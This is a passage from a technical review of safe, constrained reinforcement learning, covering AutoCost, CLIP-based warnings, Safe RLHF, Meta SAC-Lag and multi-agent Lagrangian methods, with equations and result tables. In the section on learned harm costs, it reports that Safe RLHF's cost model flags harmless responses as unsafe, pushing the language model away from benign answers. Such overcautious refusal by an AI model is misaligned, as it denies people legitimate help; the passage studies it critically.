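where D is the distance to the nearest hazard. Every step towards a hazard now has a cost. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations with a satisfactory reward, while CPO quickly reached zero violations but performed the task badly. None of the other hand-made costs that they tried gave both zero violations and good rewards.

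AutoCost automates the search for a cost function. A small neural network with 41 parameters takes the robot's hazard sensor readings as input and outputs an extra cost, which the algorithm adds to the original one. The search starts with 50 random networks and trains a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent with each. It keeps the 10% of networks whose agents cause the fewest violations and randomly changes their parameters to produce the next generation. If more than 10% of the networks reach zero violations, it keeps those whose agents earn the highest reward. Seven generations of 50 networks would take 700 training runs, most of them with violations, so the search needs a simulator.

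With the best extra cost, both algorithms reached zero violations on the task used for the search. They did the same on three other combinations of task and obstacle, and with the Car robot, without a new search. With Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero, because CPO failed to learn the task with or without the extra cost. Rewards were lower than without the extra cost. He and colleagues plotted the extra cost and found it concentrated just outside the hazard, where it acts as a safety margin. A hand-made margin also eliminated violations at the largest of the four sizes tested, but with much less reward.

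These results support changing the cost when a very strict limit fails. They don't resolve the misspecification objection, because the search uses the original cost to score each network. If that cost doesn't include damage to the vase, the search doesn't select for protecting it.

### Warnings from a vision-language model

A model that already recognises danger in images might provide a warning without such a search. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested this in *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL* with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They gave CLIP descriptions of desirable and undesirable scenes, such as a race car about to crash into a barrier, and did not train it further.

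The scores affect PPO-Lagrangian in two ways. The match with desirable scenes adds a small bonus to the reward, scaled down when CLIP's scores for the two kinds of scene are similar. The match with undesirable scenes enters the multiplier update, which becomes a step in the direction of

$$(J_c - d) + \eta_2\,(\bar{c}_{\text{clip}} - \tau) .$$

Here c̄_clip is the average score for undesirable scenes over a training epoch, τ is a reference level and η₂ is a weight. The cost itself doesn't change, and the policy never receives the images.

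Tetteh and Fleming count an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100, four times the limit of 25. The table gives the catastrophe rates in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and in a task from the Bullet Safety-Gym suite where a car must reach a goal among hazards.

| Environment | Runs per method | PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
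| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Bullet Car-Reach | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% |

On Hard, which has the densest traffic and the largest map, the 95% interval for the improvement is 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points. But some of the cars may have driven less. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it. This increase is larger than the fall in catastrophes, so driving less could explain much of the gain. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because two sets of runs with the same effective settings differed by 8.2 points on Hard.

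Tetteh and Fleming found no sign that CLIP scores gave advance warning of collisions on a simulated race track. They measured the probability that a score is higher at a step shortly before a collision than at another step without contact. A useless signal would give 0.5 and a good warning close to 1. For windows of 1 to 40 steps before contact, all 96 values were between 0.149 and 0.497, so the scores tended to be lower before a collision. They did not run this test on MetaDrive, so the result doesn't rule out some advance warning there.

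The multiplier could not have used a warning anyway, even from a perfect detector, because averaging over an epoch of 20,000 steps removes the information about when the danger occurred. With η₂ = 0.01, τ = 0.5 and an average score of 0.624, the extra term also lowers the effective limit only from 25 to about 24.999. When Tetteh and Fleming recalculated the updates of 189 runs without the term, λ never changed by more than 0.00036, so the multiplier did not cause the improvement on Hard. Adding the score to the cost at each step, as AutoCost does with its extra cost, would preserve the timing, but the scores would still have to rise before the collision.

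### Learning what counts as harm

Nobody can write a formula for the harm in a language model's response, as they can for the distance to an obstacle. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), instead asks people to compare pairs of responses. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. But a single comparison mixes helpfulness with safety, and the two can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

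Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, made this a constrained problem. Their annotators mark each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model and the harmlessness data train a cost model C. For a pair in which response w is more harmful than response l, the cost model's loss is

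$$-\log\sigma(C_w - C_l)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_w C_w)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_l C_l),$$

where σ is the sigmoid function and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term makes the more harmful response cost more, and the other two put unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. Zero is therefore a natural limit.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost below zero, but this is hard to guarantee, so they limit the average cost instead. Because costs can be negative, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. With a limit of −3, three responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +3 are acceptable because their average is −3.

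The algorithm is PPO with a multiplier that follows

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \eta\,\lambda\,(\bar C - d),$$

where C̄ is a moving average of the cost model's outputs. If λ = 1, η = 0.04, C̄ = −1 and d = −3, λ rises to 1.083. The logarithm keeps λ positive but, like softplus, makes it slow to recover from values near zero.

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds, collecting new annotations for each. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. The researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers from the second round on, so the improvement came from better data as well as the multiplier.

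A comparison with fixed penalties better isolates the effect of the learned multiplier. With fixed weights of at most 0.5 or at least 5, training improved performance on one goal but worsened it on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than the learned multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

The annotations also modestly support the conjecture that separate safety requirements are easier to learn. Annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on a single overall preference. They still disagreed on safety in about a third of cases. The cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.83% of test responses as safe or unsafe.

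### When the learned cost is wrong

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that this cost model reacts to words more than to meaning. For example, when a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock and the response advises calling a locksmith, the cost model rates the response unsafe. On XSTest, a public set of prompts containing both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, it scored 0.07 on Safe RLHF's responses, while human judges scored 0.89 and a cost model trained by Pandit and colleagues scored 0.91.

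They attribute part of this to the comparisons. Five responses to a prompt provide five safety labels but ten pairs, and each pair pushes two costs apart even if both responses are safe. The pairs can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's cost above zero. This may not be the whole explanation, because a score of 0.07 is far below the 86% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured on their own data. Different prompts or a different way of applying the model could account for some of the gap.

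The practical effect is the one the critics of constraints predicted. The multiplier pushes the language model away from harmless answers that contain alarming words, while harmful answers without such words escape the penalty. Pandit and colleagues train their own cost model on absolute labels, using 2,500 examples, and replace the multiplier with a fixed weight on the excess cost:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi) - d\big) .$$

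This penalty is zero below the limit, unlike an ordinary fixed penalty. In the earlier example with two policies, any weight above 6/35 would make the best mixture, with a cost of exactly 25, the unique optimum. The weight must still be large enough, and Pandit and colleagues chose theirs by experiment. Human judges preferred their model to Safe RLHF's in 59% of comparisons for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half. They changed both the cost model and the penalty, so these results don't show which change helped.

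Other recent work mostly changes how training enforces the constraint:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and aims to provide one.
- *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises the memory and computing needed to train a reward model, a cost model and a language model.
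- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while it generates a response.

A guarantee about the average predicted cost is only as reliable as the predictions. Researchers also reuse the same cost models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its harm signal from the cost model released with Safe RLHF, so any mistakes in that model carry over.

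*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) estimates its updates directly from human feedback instead of fitting reward models, and proves that its method converges to the global optimum. Such methods have to run slightly altered policies to collect the feedback, and these policies could themselves be harmful. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy used in training to meet the constraints, and proves that its algorithm achieves this with high probability. People still have to judge correctly which responses are harmful.

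### Letting the algorithm choose the limit

Dai and colleagues changed their limit by hand, from 0 in the first round to −3 in the next two. Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues (2024) automate this choice for SAC-Lagrangian in *Meta SAC-Lag*. They argue that finding a good limit by trial and error takes repeated training runs, which are expensive and dangerous on a real robot.

Their safety critic predicts the discounted probability of a failure, and an episode ends when one occurs. The limit d starts at 1, which no probability can exceed. Each round of training first updates the multiplier and the policy's parameters θ as usual:

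$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(J_c - d), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\big[J_r - \lambda_{\text{new}} J_c\big] .$$

J_r and J_c are now the critics' average predictions, and the entropy term is left out for simplicity. The new policy depends on d, because d affected the multiplier. The algorithm can therefore calculate how a slightly different limit would have changed the policy, which is called a meta-gradient. It moves d in the direction that raises λ_new J_c − J_r for the new policy, on a fresh batch of states. For plain gradient steps, the slope is approximately

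$$\eta_\theta\,\eta_\lambda\;\nabla J_c \cdot \big(\lambda_{\text{new}}\nabla J_c - \nabla J_r\big) .$$

Suppose the policy's only parameter is speed, and a small increase raises the predicted reward at a rate of 2 and the predicted failure probability at a rate of 0.1. With λ_new = 10, the bracket is 1 − 2 = −1 and the limit becomes stricter. With λ_new = 30, it is 3 − 2 = 1 and the limit becomes looser. The limit therefore tightens when the reward for taking risks exceeds the penalty and loosens when the penalty is larger. Honari and colleagues made this objective the opposite of the policy's so that the limit reflects the policy's worst-case performance.

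At λ_new = 20, the bracket is zero and the limit stops moving. The policy also stops changing there, because its gradient is the same bracket with the sign reversed. This happens at the best policy for any limit. Apart from the influence of entropy, the rule therefore does not determine a particular limit, and the final value depends on the course of training, including the starting multiplier and the step sizes. Honari and colleagues started from the multipliers they had tuned for SAC-Lagrangian, which ranged from 10 to 1,000 across tasks.

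The table compares the two methods in simulation, giving the return and the share of episodes that ended in a violation.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | Meta SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 956 / 42% | 813 / 49% |
| Closing a drawer | 2.2 / 69% | 63.1 / 20% |
| Driving in a circle | 11.7 / 10% | 13.8 / 31% |
| Pushing a box without toppling it | −6.6 / 66% | 7.5 / 0.4% |
| Turning an egg | 129 / 21% | 115 / 11% |

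Meta SAC-Lag had fewer violations on three tasks and more on two. On the driving task, it earned 18% more reward but had three times as many violations.

The fixed limits in this comparison, between 0.4 and 0.6, were much looser than they seem. With the cost discount of 0.6, a failure ten steps ahead adds only 0.006 to the prediction. A robot that failed after 100 steps in every episode would have an average prediction of about 0.015, far below these limits. The results therefore don't show that a learned limit is better than a strict fixed one.

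Honari and colleagues also trained a real Kinova Gen3 robot arm to carry a mug of coffee and pour it into another cup. Collisions and spills counted as violations, and the reward contained no penalty for spills or jerky movement. The arm learned the task and performed comparably to policies trained in simulation and then transferred to it. In simulation, adding reward terms for smooth movement raised the success rate, while relying on the spill constraint gave less jerk and similar acceleration. They did not train the real arm with a fixed limit for comparison.

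In a CMDP, the limit is the amount of harm a person is willing to accept, but a limit chosen this way doesn't have that meaning. Meta SAC-Lag can loosen the limit when the penalty is large, so an agent may satisfy its constraint because the limit was loosened. The data also can't show how serious a failure is. If each recorded violation were an injured bystander instead of spilled coffee, the rewards and costs could be identical, and the algorithm would choose the same limit. A designer could keep some of the automatic tuning by letting the algorithm adjust d only below a maximum set by a person, so that a person still decides how much harm is acceptable.

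## What changes when several agents share the constraint

When a second robot joins the first on the same floor, the two usually need separate policies, each acting on what its own robot's sensors show. If one network controlled both, the pair would be a single agent with a longer list of actions, and SAC-Lagrangian would apply unchanged. With separate policies, the problem becomes a constrained Markov game, a CMDP in which several policies choose actions at the same time. In the cooperative version, all agents receive the same reward.

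Most of the algorithm carries over, including the safety critic's target and the multiplier update. Write o_i for what agent i observes and π_i for its policy. Each actor then minimises almost the same loss as before:

$$J_{\pi_i} = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i) - Q_r(s,a_1,\dots,a_n) + \lambda\,Q_c(s,a_1,\dots,a_n)\big] .$$

In this version the critics see the whole state and every agent's action, which is practical because the robots need only their actors after training. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) describes this arrangement, centralised training with decentralised execution, as a foundational paradigm of the field. A designer could instead give each agent a critic that sees only that agent's data. This takes less computation when there are many agents, but each critic then has to treat the other agents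 as an unpredictable part of the environment.

### One limit or one per agent

The designer also has to decide whether the limit applies to the team's total cost or to each agent's cost. Suppose robot 1 has a cost of 20 per episode and robot 2 has a cost of 10. Under a shared limit of 25, the team is over by 5. With a learning rate of η = 0.001, the single multiplier rises by 0.005 and both robots face a larger penalty. Under separate limits of 12.5, robot 1 is over by 7.5 and robot 2 is under by 2.5. Robot 1's multiplier rises by 0.0075, while robot 2's falls by 0.0025, but not below zero.

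Any pair of policies that meets both separate limits also meets the shared one, so the best return under the shared limit is at least as high. The difference can be large. Suppose each unit of cost avoided loses 0.5 reward for robot 1 and 0.1 for robot 2. The shared limit can then be met with the least lost reward if robot 2 cuts its cost from 10 to 5, which loses 0.5. Separate limits require robot 1 to cut 7.5, which loses 3.75. A single multiplier favours the solution that loses less reward, because at any λ between 0.1 and 0.5, robot 2 gains by reducing its cost but robot 1 does not.

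This is only an advantage if it doesn't matter which robot causes the cost. If the cost is damage to the robots and they belong to different owners, a shared limit can leave one owner with most of the damage, much as a limit on the average lets open layouts offset crowded ones. A designer can also combine a team limit with individual ones. Each limit then has its own multiplier, and each actor's loss has one penalty term for every limit that applies to that actor.

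### The other agents keep changing

A robot's safety cost can rise even if its own policy stays the same. If robot 2 learns to drive faster, robot 1 may have more collisions. When each robot has its own cost limit, those collisions raise robot 1's multiplier, even though only robot 2's policy changed.

This also makes the replay buffer less reliable, because the same action may now lead to a different outcome from the one stored. Suppose robot 1 stores only its own actions, and the buffer contains many entries into a narrow doorway. Robot 2 used to give way nine times out of ten, but now gives way only four times out of ten. If a collision costs 1, the expected cost of entering is 0.1 based on the old data, but is now 0.6.

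Storing all the agents' actions and giving them to the critic removes this error. The critic can then learn separate costs for entering while robot 2 waits and for entering at the same time, and neither cost changes when robot 2's policy does. To compute the critic's target, the algorithm samples each agent's next action from its current policy. The actor's loss should also use actions newly sampled from the other agents' current policies, or robot 1 will learn to respond to robot 2's old behaviour. The stored states still come from older policies, though, and now every agent's policy has changed since the algorithm stored them.

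A shared multiplier can also become unstable as the team grows. If n identical robots each choose between the earlier policies A and B under a total cost limit of 25n, their total cost responds n times as strongly to a change in λ as one robot's cost does. Each update therefore multiplies the difference between λ and its solution by 1 − 300nη/α. With η = 0.001 and α = 1, this factor is 0.7 for one robot, −0.2 for four and −1.1 for seven, so λ no longer settles with seven. Dividing η by n restores the factor for one robot.

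### MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced the two usual reference methods. MACPO extends Constrained Policy Optimization to several agents, and MAPPO-Lagrangian does the same for PPO with learned multipliers. Both are on-policy, so they don't have the problem of stale data. The agents share one reward and one reward critic, but each has its own costs, limits and cost critics.

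In both methods, the agents update their policies one at a time, in random order, so each can account for the changes already made. Suppose robot 1's new policy takes a recorded action with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2. Robot 2's update then multiplies that step's estimated benefit by 1.5, which approximates using data collected with robot 1's new policy.

This correction applies only to the reward. In Gu and colleagues' formulation, an agent's cost at each step depends on the state and its own action, and other agents affect it only through later states. Their example is a car that runs a red light and makes traffic dangerous later. In MAPPO-Lagrangian, each agent's penalty includes only its own costs, so the car that ran the light is not penalized for the danger to the others.

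The theory deals with this by keeping every policy change small enough that it can't break another agent's limit. Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised algorithm never lowers the expected reward and meets every limit at every iteration. The proof requires exact knowledge of how each action affects reward and cost, and a bound on the policy change in every state. It also assumes that the starting joint policy meets the limits, although the pseudocode allows unsafe ones. MACPO uses sampled estimates and bounds only the average policy change, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply to it. When no acceptable step exists, MACPO takes one that only reduces the cost.

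Gu and colleagues tested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with five seeds per task, mostly on simulated robots whose joints they divided among several agents. In one version of HalfCheetah, for example, two agents control three joints each. Both methods quickly learned to meet their cost limits, while three unconstrained methods largely violated them. MACPO's cost fell more steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward. Neither earned more than HAPPO, the best of the unconstrained methods.

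These tasks are a weak test of separate limits. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the cost depends on the torso's position, such as whether it is within 1.8 metres of a wall. All the agents move the same torso, so their costs should be identical.

It is also unclear how much MAPPO-Lagrangian's multipliers change during training. The published pseudocode resets them to zero whenever an agent updates its policy, then takes five steps at the listed step size of 10⁻³, which raises a multiplier by only 0.005 per unit of measured violation. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) reports that the official code uses a step size of 10⁻⁷, so the starting value largely determines the multiplier throughout training. In that case, the penalty is nearly fixed. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists insensitivity to the starting value as one of the method's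 advantages, which is hard to reconcile with such a small step size.

### Finding out who caused the cost

When a cost belongs to the whole team, the multiplier can't show which agent should change its behaviour. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three robots pushing a shared package towards an obstacle. It may be best for one robot to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. If all three receive the same penalty, their corrections can conflict and leave the package stuck.

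PPO is especially prone to this problem because it makes a recorded action less likely if the team's cost after it was high, even if that robot didn't cause the cost. Such errors average out over many samples, but they slow learning. SAC's actor instead follows the slope of the safety critic with respect to its own action. If a robot's action has no effect on the cost, an accurate critic has a slope of zero there, and the penalty does not change the action. A multi-agent SAC-Lagrangian with a joint critic therefore assigns some of the responsibility automatically, but only as accurately as the critic has learned each agent's effect.

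SafeDiSTL, which builds on PPO, calculates the shares explicitly. It first defines an episode's cost as its worst violation, such as the deepest overlap between package and obstacle. A step adds cost only if it sets a new maximum. If the overlap is 0.1, then 0.3, then 0.2, the added costs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0. The algorithm then differentiates the episode's safety margin through the simulator's equations of motion, which gives the sensitivity z_{i,t} of the margin to agent i's action at step t. With N agents and an added cost of Δc_t, agent i's share is

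$$\tilde c_{i,t} = N\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}} .$$

For three robots with sensitivities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an added cost of 0.2, the shares are 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06. Their average is still 0.2. Each actor learns from its own share, while a single multiplier adjusts to the team's actual cost, so dividing the responsibility doesn't change what the limit means.

Zheng and colleagues compared SafeDiSTL with Gu and colleagues' methods and with MAPPO, which has no constraint, using six seeds for each. For the package-moving task, the table gives the percentages of episodes in which the package reached the goal, in which it never touched an obstacle, and in which it did both.

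| Obstacles | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 / 10.4 / 8.8 | 0 / 9.1 / 0 | 33.9 / 33.4 / 7.0 | 42.2 / 82.0 / 35.6 |
| 2 | 38.6 / 4.5 / 2.5 | 0 / 8.0 / 0 | 26.6 / 22.8 / 4.5 | 23.8 / 55.4 / 16.2 |
| 3 | 17.9 / 2.6 / 1.0 | 0 / 7.5 / 0 | 17.1 / 21.2 / 2.2 | 13.1 / 17.4 / 3.5 |

With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL completed the task safely five times as often as MAPPO-Lagrangian, which did so slightly less often than unconstrained MAPPO. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL's lead was small, and it touched obstacles more often than MAPPO-Lagrangian. In a separate task, six agents controlled traffic into a city centre with a limit on the number of vehicles. The constrained methods reduced violations to about the same level, but SafeDiSTL kept 71.4% of MAPPO's completed trips, compared with 47.6% for MACPO and 42.5% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

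Some of this advantage may come from how the methods handle their multipliers. SafeDiSTL carries its multiplier over from one update to the next, while the MAPPO-Lagrangian baseline resets its multipliers at each update, as in Gu and colleagues' pseudocode. The two methods also measure cost differently.

The sensitivities also have a weakness. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the size of an agent's influence but not its direction, so a robot that pulls the package away from the obstacle can receive as large a share as one that pushes it closer. The method also needs either a differentiable simulator or many extra simulations to estimate the sensitivities. Using it with SAC would raise another problem, because the stored shares depend on what all the agents did later in the episode, under policies they may no longer follow.

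### Multi-agent versions of SAC

Zhu and colleagues describe two methods that combine multi-agent SAC with learned multipliers. HASAC-Lag is the closest equivalent of SAC-Lagrangian. It has a central critic that estimates the expected cost, and it updates a single multiplier with a plain gradient step on the episode cost. As they describe it, the method doesn't use PID control, CVaR critics or state-wise multipliers, which are the main single-agent refinements.

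In WCMASAC, each agent has its own multiplier, and the critic estimates the CVaR of the cost, as in WCSAC. Separate limits on each agent's CVaR don't control whether the agents fail together. Suppose each of two robots has a cost of 100 in a tenth of its episodes and 0 in the rest, so each has a CVaR of 100 at ρ = 0.1. The team's CVaR is 200 if their bad episodes always coincide and 100 if they never do. A designer who cares about the worst outcomes for the whole team would need to constrain the team's cost directly.

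*Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024) argues against updating the multiplier directly from the cost critic, partly because of the kind of bias that Wu and colleagues measured in single-agent SAC-Lagrangian. HASAC-Lag avoids this problem by using recorded costs. The paper's own method, MA-DELC, controls voltage in power networks and also has a replay buffer and separate critics for reward and cost.

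Spoor and colleagues found no consistent advantage for PID control over the plain update in their single-agent tests, but a shared multiplier might benefit more from PID's damping as the number of agents grows.

### A guarantee for two competing agents

*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) proves that a shared multiplier can work for two competing agents. One player tries to maximise a reward and the other to minimise it, but the sum of their costs has to stay within a common limit. Either player could cause a violation, so the designer has to decide which to penalise. Ding and colleagues penalise both, with one multiplier that rises when the players' combined cost exceeds the limit.

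The algorithm starts without a model of how actions affect the players' states. It estimates one from experience and explores by choosing optimistically among the models that fit the data. After T episodes, with high probability, both the total violation and the regret are at most proportional to √T, up to logarithmic factors. Regret measures how far the players' results fall short of an equilibrium in which neither could do better alone without breaking the limit. The bound on the average violation per episode therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes.

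The violation is a running total in which episodes under the limit offset episodes over it. The theorem therefore covers the whole run rather than the final pair of policies, like Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' result for one agent. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, and at least one pair of policies that stays strictly below the limit.

The rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, but the average cost of each action must stay fixed. Ding and colleagues explain that if the constraint could also change arbitrarily, no algorithm could make both regret and violation grow more slowly than T, even against an opponent with a fixed policy. Two robots that learn independently can face a similar problem, because each one's costs shift as the other learns.

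The players must also move independently, so neither player's actions can affect how the other moves. This excludes robots that meet in a doorway or carry a package together.
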